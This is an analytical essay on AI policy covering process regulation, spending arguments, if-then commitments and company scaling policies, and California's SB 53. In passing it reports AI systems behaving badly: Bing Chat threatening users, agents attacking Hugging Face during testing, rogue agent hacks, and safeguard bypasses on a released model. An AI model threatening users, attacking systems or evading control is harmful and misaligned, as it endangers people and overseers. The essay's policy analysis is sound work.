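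Winter and Bullock would have governments spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on such measures. That budget is radical, although the measures themselves are not especially so. Taxpayers would bear the cost, while the burden on companies would stay negligible. Winter and Bullock call these policies "win-win" but concede that most would be redundant if AI progress levelled off. That makes them low-regret rather than no-regret, at least where they don't also reduce a present harm.

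### Why the existing evidence may be biased

Casper and colleagues doubt that a government can simply wait and read the research, because several biases affect what researchers study and publish. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler biases in how it describes people remain and are harder to detect.

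A good record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during its 1986 launch, and those successes helped engineers to discount the warnings. AI researchers often work for or receive money from the companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen academics who called for evidence-based policy had business affiliations that their article didn't disclose. A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Readers should have been told about these affiliations, though they don't refute the academics' arguments.

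Most of these biases would make AI look safer than it is, but others, such as the one Narayanan and Kapoor suspect among forecasters, could make it look more dangerous. The argument is therefore a better reason to collect more reliable evidence than to assume that the hidden evidence is bad.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of 2,664 public comments sent to US federal agencies about AI, also complicates the claim about industry influence. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study found little sign that companies were using comments alone to flood regulators with technical information. This is consistent with the argument of Casper and colleagues, who are concerned with how research gets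 made. It may even help their case, because regulators have more reason to require disclosure if the companies that know most about their models volunteer little.

### Process and substantive regulation

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation.

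Casper and colleagues argue that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to delay a ban, though not always a decisive one, but that it is a reason to introduce a registration rule. A mistaken ban can deprive people of a useful product, whereas a mistaken registration rule makes some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Registration also lets the government learn which models exist. They will therefore accept a crude threshold based on computing power for a registration rule, but would want a careful cost-benefit analysis before a government used one to forbid anything.

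They list 15 objectives for process regulation. A government institute would study risks and evaluate models. Developers would register their most capable systems, including those they keep for internal use. They would also document eight things:

- each system's intended uses and basic facts such as its scale
- their own assessment of its risks
- an independent assessment
- their plans for reducing the risks
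- how people use the system after release, and with what effects
- security measures
- the computing power they use
- procedures for shutting the system down

Regulators would receive the full documents, and the public would receive a redacted version. Courts could compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining objectives are to label AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers, and ensure that serious incidents are reported promptly.

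In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked how far six countries and the European Union had met these objectives. The table tallies their results. Anything a government had only proposed counts as not in place.

| Jurisdiction | Fully in place | Partly in place | Not in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 14 |
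| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 15 |

Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States each had a government AI institute and nothing else on the list. Brazil's legislature was considering a bill that would have at least partly met six of the objectives. Some of this has since changed, notably through transparency laws in California and New York, but the count shows that most governments were requiring little evidence while politicians argued that there was too little evidence to act.

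### How documentation changes behaviour

Most of the 15 objectives require documentation. Casper and colleagues expect this to make companies more careful as well as more open, because courts can order a company to hand over its internal documents. Without a legal duty to keep records, a company has a reason to avoid creating them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may later implicate the company in a lawsuit.

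A company that must document risks cannot avoid having a record of what it knew. Suppose the law requires a risk assessment, and the assessment finds that a model can help people break into banks. If the company releases the model unchanged and someone uses it for a robbery, the victims can show that the company knew about the risk. Fixing the problem before release may therefore be cheaper. Casper and colleagues call this the "7D effect", short for a deliberately long name that begins "Duty to Due Diligence".

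The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence given for it consists of legal examples rather than any measurement of how AI developers respond. It also has a weak point, because a company that has to assess itself can write a vague report that finds very little. Independent assessments and comparisons in court should make this harder, but in February 2025 none of the seven jurisdictions let courts make such comparisons, and none fully required independent assessments.

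### Does a 5% chance of success justify any spending?

Winter and Bullock defend their almost unlimited budget by arguing that even if a measure has a 95% chance of wasting its money, a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on the most important invention in history would justify the cost "a thousand times over in expectation". For this to hold, the benefit of a success must be 20,000 times the cost. A $100 million programme would have to bring benefits worth $2 trillion, and "some positive impact" could be much smaller than that.

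US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, a measure with a 5% chance of lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.01 percentage points is worth 0.05 × 0.0001 × $10 million = $50 per person, or about $17 billion for a country of 340 million. That would pay for an excellent testing institute. If the measure lowered the risk by a hundredth as much, it would be worth $170 million, and a government could easily spend more than that on it.

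Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats the question more formally. His baseline is a 1% risk of extinction, half of which spending could remove. To a good approximation, the first dollar is worth spending only if

ξ × T × W > 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a full year's national income would eliminate, T is the number of years before the danger arrives, and W is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of income. With ξ = 0.5, T = 10 and W = 0.6, the product is 3, and the best budget turns out to be 15.8% of national income every year. But if spending had only a 5% chance of being this effective and otherwise achieved nothing, the product would fall to 0.15 and the best budget would be zero. Counting the welfare of a future generation as large as the present one would triple the figure to 0.45, which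 is still too low.

That is a harsh test of Winter and Bullock's example, because a small testing institute might reduce risk far more per dollar than Jones assumes. Across 10 million simulations of his model with different assumptions, the best budget averaged 8.1% of national income and was at least 1% in 65% of cases. But it was zero in 33% of cases, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

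Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that even at a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid it. But they assume that this sacrifice guarantees a good outcome, which no government programme can do. Together, these figures support spending far more than is spent now, provided governments check whether each measure works.

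### How heavy are the burdens?

Winter and Bullock give a good example of a light duty. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that companies building the most advanced models report their safety test results and security measures. By their account, about five companies would have had to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes, but none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

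Sending the email costs almost nothing, but running the tests it describes can be expensive. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to run many of these tests. If so, the duty adds little burden but also produces little new information, and it matters mainly for companies that would otherwise break their promises or never make any.

Governments would learn more from independent audits and detailed internal records, but these also cost companies more and put their trade secrets at greater risk. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that audits are "not quite as light-touch" as reporting. A government will therefore struggle to obtain a great deal of new information while keeping the burden on companies negligible.

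They reason that a 5% chance of improving the outcome justifies almost any public expense, but the same reasoning might justify a heavy burden on companies too. They would answer that slower innovation can also lead to deaths. That is a fair answer, but it means weighing each burden against its benefits instead of assuming that the high stakes justify it.

### Is process regulation neutral?

Casper and colleagues describe their objectives as "fully risk-agnostic", meaning that a government can adopt them without first deciding which AI risks are real. People with very different fears about AI can support the same reporting duty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which followed Newsom's veto of SB 1047, also treats transparency as a way to generate evidence. It counts modelling and simulation as evidence, as well as observed harm.

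But the objectives are not neutral. Casper and colleagues want documentation to change how companies behave, and letting courts compare developers could increase a company's liability. Most of the objectives also involve collecting information about danger. Reports on how people use a model might record its benefits, but nobody would have to document what patients lost because a medical product arrived late. A regulator with detailed files on harm but little on benefits may come to favour restriction, even if every file is accurate.

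Critics call this a slippery slope to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that any stricter rules would follow because the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information. The reply is convincing as long as officials also collect evidence about benefits. It is a weaker answer to supporters of a moratorium, who believe some models are too dangerous to build however well the developer documents them.

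### Would more capacity lead to overuse?

Winter and Bullock take seriously the worry that a government that builds the capacity to intervene will start to find reasons to use it. They answer that testing, hiring and reporting are not easily abused, and that elected officials can supervise the agencies. In a shorter statement of the case, Bullock (2026) adds that companies may benefit too, because if the public suddenly demanded regulation, companies would probably prefer a government that could target it competently.

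The US government's actions in June 2026 provide some evidence for this view. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes an executive order that explicitly barred mandatory licensing. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department prohibited foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, but officials disclosed no specific threat. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the department eased the restrictions on 26 June and removed them a few days later.

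According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Officials had no AI licensing law, so they used a trade law. This supports Winter and Bullock's view that withholding new powers doesn't prevent heavy-handed action, but gives less support to their hope that better-informed officials will act more gently. The James Madison Institute, which opposes compulsory approval, points out that a federal centre was already testing leading models before release, with the companies' agreement.

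Later events support the critics. The executive order had called for a voluntary framework for advanced models, but the Center for American Progress argues that the export controls turned it into a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. The James Madison Institute warns that the conditions for approval could widen. They now concern guardrails against cyberweapons, but a later administration could deny approval because a model's outputs disagree with federal policy.

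Good staff may not prevent this. Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, an essay about the use of AI in government, that unless agencies' incentives change, greater capacity may make their justifications look better without improving their decisions. Winter and Bullock rely on Congress and the White House to keep agencies in check, but White House oversight is a poor safeguard when the White House wants to go further, and the administration itself imposed the controls in June.

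### Flexible powers and democratic control

Some of the proposed measures do more than collect information. Winter and Bullock want regulators, rather than legislators, to define which models a law covers. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new law to change the limit, whereas an agency could have revised its definition much faster.

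The drawback is that unelected officials would make important decisions. Legislators probably wrote the $100 million limit into the bill to reassure small companies that the bill would never apply to them, and a regulator who can change the definition at will cannot offer that assurance. Winter and Bullock would limit what the legislature delegates and keep the agency answerable to elected officials. They also argue that in a crisis, an unprepared government might resort to something much less democratic, such as taking over AI development in a secret national project.

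Because of the danger of deliberate abuse, they propose no expansion of emergency powers, though it would be an obvious measure. Such powers would help a government stop a dangerous model quickly, but it could also use them to punish a company it disliked. They think the US government was doing this in its contract dispute with Anthropic. They suggest that the law should let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also favour capacities, such as safety testing, that they think protect citizens without making it easier to threaten them.

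### Could private governance be enough?

Another objection is that private bodies could do most of this work better. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a market in which private regulators compete to oversee AI companies, and Dean Ball has proposed a similar scheme. Winter and Bullock like the flexibility of these proposals but note that both rely on a capable government office to license the private regulators and remove bad ones. A group of companies might also write excellent safety standards but have no legal means of making a reckless competitor follow them.

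Liability has a similar limit. Companies take more care if they must pay for the harm they cause, but courts need evidence of what went wrong, and compensation is little use after a catastrophe. Supporters of private governance therefore have good reason to want some public capacity, though they may want much less than Winter and Bullock do.

### When should preparation give way to regulation?

Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may one day be insufficient, and that substantive regulation could be necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing. They don't specify what evidence would show that these conditions had been met.

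Amodei thinks it already has, so he calls for licensing. He writes that Anthropic and other safety advocates had focused on measures that kept options open because little else seemed possible and because a law written too early might have missed the real risks. Bullock, writing a month later, still advised governments to avoid over-regulation in the short term.

Governments could build every institution on Winter and Bullock's list and still face this disagreement, with officials drawing different conclusions from the same test results. The flexible tools Winter and Bullock recommend include if-then commitments, which would require the government to settle at least part of the argument in advance.

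## If-then commitments as responses agreed in advance

An if-then commitment fixes the response to a danger before anyone knows whether the danger will appear. A company or regulator declares that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that it will delay release or development if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank.

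People who disagree about the future can support the same if-then commitment. Someone who expects AI to help novices make biological weapons within a year will expect the commitment to require strong safeguards soon, while someone who thinks this will never happen will expect it to require little more than some testing. The newsletter Transformer noted a striking resemblance between if-then commitments and the blueprint that Bommasani and colleagues wanted. The idea therefore appeals to some people who want binding rules to wait as well as to people who would act sooner. But supporters also have to agree on how to tell when the capability has appeared, and the evidence on that can be ambiguous too.

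### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's main example concerns a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons.

| Part | Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Capability | Advising a malicious novice on how to make and release a catastrophically damaging weapon |
| Threshold | Someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months would have more than a 10% chance of success |
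| Test | Anything from laboratory trials with volunteers to written questions about biology |
| Safeguards | Determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists are very unlikely to obtain the model's weights |
| Who decides | The developer at first, later with outside auditors and regulators |
| If the safeguards aren't ready | The developer doesn't release the model or even store it, and probably pauses development before reaching that point |

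The test is the hardest part. Nobody can responsibly run the obvious experiment, which is to give novices a laboratory and the model and ask them to build a weapon. Researchers can ask volunteers to carry out similar steps with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model in an online chat, then use the transcripts to write quick automated tests.

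Most tests in use in 2024 were simpler still, with tasks easier than the real one. If a model fails an easy task, its developer can be fairly confident that it would also fail the real one. The developer learns much less if the model passes. These simpler tests are therefore better at ruling out a danger than at confirming it, and as models improve and pass more of them, developers will more often be unable to do either.

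Judging the safeguards is a little easier. A red team, preferably from outside the company, tries to get dangerous advice out of the model and approves the safeguards only if it can't. To judge whether the model's weights are secure, companies can use RAND's guidelines on the security needed against different kinds of thieves.

### The first policies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. In the wording PC Gamer quotes, the system implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its ability to build them outstripped its safety procedures.

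OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, which graded risk in each of four categories from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was less definite. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause release or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. It decided case by case which safeguards each capability required.

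At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including these three, promised to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The companies would set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they had chosen them, and monitor how close their models came to them. They would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold. They made no exception for what their rivals might do, but they kept control of the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate".

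### What happened to the promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, argues that the overall risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

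The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some promises to delay survive, but they depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
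| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The ability to help terrorists make a weapon would not by itself require a delay under these promises, although Anthropic plans to keep its existing safeguards against that danger.

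The promises also don't cover the case that worries Anthropic most, a careless rival close behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that would oblige it to wait.

OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025. The Decoder reports that models at the new "High" level need safeguards before release, while models at the "Critical" level also need them during development. This still implies that development must stop if a Critical model's safeguards aren't ready. But OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind similarly warned in its 2025 revision that its adoption of the measures might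 depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Karnofsky suggested something like this in 2024, when he wrote that early voluntary commitments could include an "escape clause" allowing a company to stop complying if a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. A company with this clause has to keep its promise unless it can point to such a rival, whereas Anthropic's present policy (version 3.4) requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that all of them are careful. When nobody knows how far the rivals have got, the escape clause therefore favours waiting, while the present policy lets Anthropic continue.

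thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. The change is certainly hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which did not depend on competitors. Anthropic can reply that it always described its policy as a living document, and that admitting it might not pause alone is more honest than keeping a promise it expects to break. But a commitment is useful to other companies largely because they can rely on it. If every developer will be careful only when the others are, each needs some way to find out what the others are doing.

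Anthropic now also publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals that it grades in public. It describes the goals as ambitious but not as hard commitments. One was to build an internal method for finding ways round its safeguards that worked at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished this in October 2026, almost three months early. This is a real improvement, but no goal of this kind obliges the company to stop, and a company is likely to meet goals that it sets at an achievable level.

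### Setting the trigger early enough

The lead-time rule from flood planning applies to these triggers with one addition, since developers test models at intervals instead of watching them continuously:

minimum warning time = time between tests + time needed to build the safeguards

Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs four months to build the safeguards. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger the day after a test. The company finds out three months later and finishes the safeguards four months after that, so it has to set the trigger at least seven months of progress before the danger point.

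If safeguards take seven months to prepare, a test score rises by 2 points a month, and the danger begins at 80, the trigger should be no higher than 80 − 7 × 2 = 66. If progress then doubles to 4 points a month, a model will go from 66 to 80 in three and a half months, while the safeguards may still take seven. The company must then either pause for up to three and a half months or work with a dangerous model that it cannot yet secure. A promise to pause therefore matters most when progress is faster than the company expected.

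By the same sum, testing less often requires a lower trigger. Anthropic (2026) explains that it extended its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 because the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. Large increases in computing power would still prompt new tests sooner. If the safeguards take four months to build, a six-month interval raises the minimum warning time to ten months and lowers the trigger in the example to 60.

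In the same revision, however, Anthropic removed a fixed safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. It concluded that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure, and decided to rely on informal estimates of how quickly a model might improve. That assessment of the science is fair, but if nobody can estimate the margin well, there is a good case for making it larger.

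Companies can also prepare safeguards early, which shortens the time they need to respond. Karnofsky expected if-then commitments to help with planning, since a company that predicts a capability in two years can start hiring security staff now. If the safeguards already exist when the trigger is met, the company needs to allow only for the interval between tests.

### False alarms and misses

An early trigger will sometimes go off for a harmless model, while a late one may miss a dangerous model. How early to set the trigger depends on the response it starts.

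Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company trains 20 models and two are dangerous. An early trigger goes off for both dangerous models and six harmless ones. A late trigger goes off for one dangerous model and one harmless one. Each dangerous model that a trigger misses causes a loss of 200. The response is either a set of safeguards, with a loss of 5 each time, or a long pause, with a loss of 60. Suppose also that either response prevents the harm completely.

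| Trigger | Alarms | Dangerous models missed | Total loss with safeguards | Total loss with pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 | 0 | 40 | 480 |
| Late | 2 | 1 | 210 | 320 |

The early trigger is much better for safeguards, and the late one is better for pauses. A response is worthwhile on average if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds the cost of the response divided by the harm it would prevent. That threshold is 5/200, or 2.5%, for the safeguards and 60/200, or 30%, for the pause. A sensible commitment might therefore require safeguards as soon as tests cannot rule out the danger, and a pause only when the evidence is stronger. If the harm were 2,000 instead of 200, the pause would be worthwhile above 3%.

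Responding to a false alarm has drawbacks in practice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's stricter monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and reports great cost and delays to the company's research. Safeguards on a released model can inconvenience legitimate users, such as a biologist whose question resembles a dangerous one.

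### Acting when tests cannot rule out the danger

In 2025, two AI developers took precautions against their models being used to help make biological weapons because they could not rule out the danger. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, although it had not established that the model had reached the relevant threshold. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as a High-level model for biology without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

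This was a reasonable use of a low-regret measure. The public got the models, and if the danger was real, the safeguards made it harder to exploit. But the measure has no obvious end, because Anthropic now plans to maintain or improve these protections over time, and it is hard to see what test result would justify removing them. If the evidence never becomes clear, biologists and other users will have to put up with the drawbacks indefinitely.

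Anthropic had more trouble with a threshold for automated AI research, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. As with biology, it took a precaution without first settling the question, this time by publishing a report on the danger of sabotage by the model. The policy required such a report only for models that crossed the threshold.

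The clearest test of an if-then commitment came in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also paused reinforcement learning (training that uses rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

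OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. The company had begun to respond more than three weeks earlier, before it was sure. OpenAI's own later assessment therefore justified the precaution, but no one can yet conclude the same about the biological safeguards of 2025.

The commitment does not fully explain OpenAI's response, because the company was also reacting to its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The trigger worked, but much of the preparation that the commitment was supposed to prompt came afterwards. A critic had observed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet worked out what to do about Critical capabilities. When one appeared, OpenAI was still defining new security requirements and moving work to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it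 was also revising the framework itself.

### Dangers that nobody listed

Companies can write triggers only for dangers they have thought of. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because its hacking ability had increased sharply. The company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic could still release the model more widely later, and the restriction protected systems that the model might have helped criminals to attack. If the danger turned out to be small, Anthropic would have lost some sales for a time and other users would have had to wait.

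The decision was precautionary, but it did not come from an if-then commitment. Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage sensitive work, and one for automated research. None is for hacking, and the policy's record of changes lists no such threshold added or removed since April. Anthropic therefore seems to have acted on its own judgement, and it could have decided to release the model instead.

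The agents that attacked Hugging Face must have come from models that OpenAI rated below its Critical threshold for hacking, because Astra, the first model it placed at that level, played no part in the attack. OpenAI's framework reserved safeguards during development for Critical models. OpenAI was already monitoring the training and internal use it considered most risky, but not every test in which a model could use software tools. The harm came from a model's behaviour during testing as much as from its maximum ability, and a capability threshold is poorly suited to catching such behaviour.

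Karnofsky anticipated part of this problem. He warned that commitments written now might look ill-conceived later, and that they suit dangers companies can prevent in advance better than harms that build up through many small incidents. But he argued that the same safeguard can often protect against several dangers. Strong security for a model's weights, for instance, is useful whether a thief wants help with a virus, a cyberattack or something nobody has thought of. In a later paper, Karnofsky (2024) discussed which capabilities would make suitable triggers. A longer list of triggers helps but requires more tests, and companies still need some general safeguards that do not depend on a trigger.

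Several of the pauses of 2026 did not depend on an if-then commitment. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He may extend it if he isn't satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

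These decisions count against the prediction that competition makes it impossible for one company to pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, found that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the November delay. But six weeks is short, and a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. Because the decision depends on whether the chief executive is satisfied, outsiders cannot plan around it.

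Anthropic has also adopted a precaution that needs no capability test. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes a 14-day wait, which may be lengthened over time, before the company uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The wait resembles the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied, except that the company sets the limit itself. A fixed wait does not depend on an accurate test, but it also delays harmless models, and two weeks may be too short to discover a subtle problem.

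### Companies that set their own thresholds

A company that writes its own thresholds can move them as its models approach them. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that the standard no longer required protecting the model's weights from sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, rather than theft by a few employees.

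The threshold for automated research changed in a similar way. Two weeks after Anthropic reported how hard it had become to rule out that a model had crossed the entry-level threshold, version 3.0 of its policy used a more demanding one based on a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross this threshold if AI made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors kept the overall pace steady. Anthropic wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admitted had been difficult to define.

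There are reasonable explanations for each change. Anthropic also has a separate sabotage threshold that applies to less capable models, so the February revision did not simply weaken its policy. But an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company moved a threshold because it learned something or because compliance had become inconvenient. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports a similar change, in which OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its rules for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

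The companies also judge their own compliance. At OpenAI, an internal safety group advises and management decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide, but the board and the company's oversight trust must also approve any decision that depends heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous. Anthropic promises a full external review only when a model crosses the research threshold and the public version of its risk report leaves out important information, though the trust can request one at other times. Outside reviewers would have the most influence if they could examine threshold changes before they took effect.

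### Conditional rules in law

Karnofsky never expected voluntary commitments to be enough. He thought companies could try different tests and safeguards, that formal standards and outside audits would follow, and that within about two years governments might be able to write regulations based on the tests and safeguards that worked. A law could bind careless companies as well as careful ones, which would address Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise to pause, at least within one country.

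Some laws already build on company policies. Williams and Freund give California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act as examples in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a promise in that document can be illegal. But the developer chooses the thresholds and can revise them. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a promise in the policy does not automatically become a legal duty.

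A stronger law would name the capability, the tester and the consequence. The two years of experiments that Karnofsky hoped for have not produced an agreed set of rules that such a law could copy. Anthropic found that listing the required safeguards in advance was too rigid, and says it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe and that independent bodies judge whether the argument is adequate. This approach is more flexible, but companies would know less about what they have to do, and much would depend on how competent and independent those bodies are.

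Legislators could still decide who makes the judgement, how quickly a company must report a worrying result, and what happens while the evidence is unclear, all without predicting the technology. The costs worked out above suggest that safeguards should apply by default until the developer can rule out the danger, but that a compulsory pause should require stronger evidence. Legislators could also require public reasons for any change to a threshold.

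Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that combines risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI self-improvement and control over the pace of development. But he regards stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted OpenAI's similar position that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, rather than private companies acting alone.

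National rules would leave foreign competitors free to continue. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) therefore proposes a conditional treaty, under which developers above a threshold of computing power would face audits, and an international network of safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Compliance would be hard to verify. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and argued that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped.

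## Transparency duties and what they reveal

Nobody can hold a developer to an if-then commitment without knowing what it promised and what its tests found. Governments can demand this information by law, as California has done since January 2026 under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law's first year gives some evidence on whether transparency duties are light enough to be worth having if the risk proves small, and informative enough to be useful if it proves grave.

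### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* called "trust but verify". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence so that public bodies can check it. The law therefore doesn't limit what a company may build or release.

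According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All these developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates, must also:

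- publish a safety framework and comply with it, covering its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights, among other things
- publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to the framework
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results, when it releases a new model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses

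The last duty also covers models that a company never releases.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only risks that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition also applies a version of the marginal risk test by excluding risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. These limits keep the burden down, but they also leave the law doing little about everyday harms such as fraud, so it is at best a low-regret measure.

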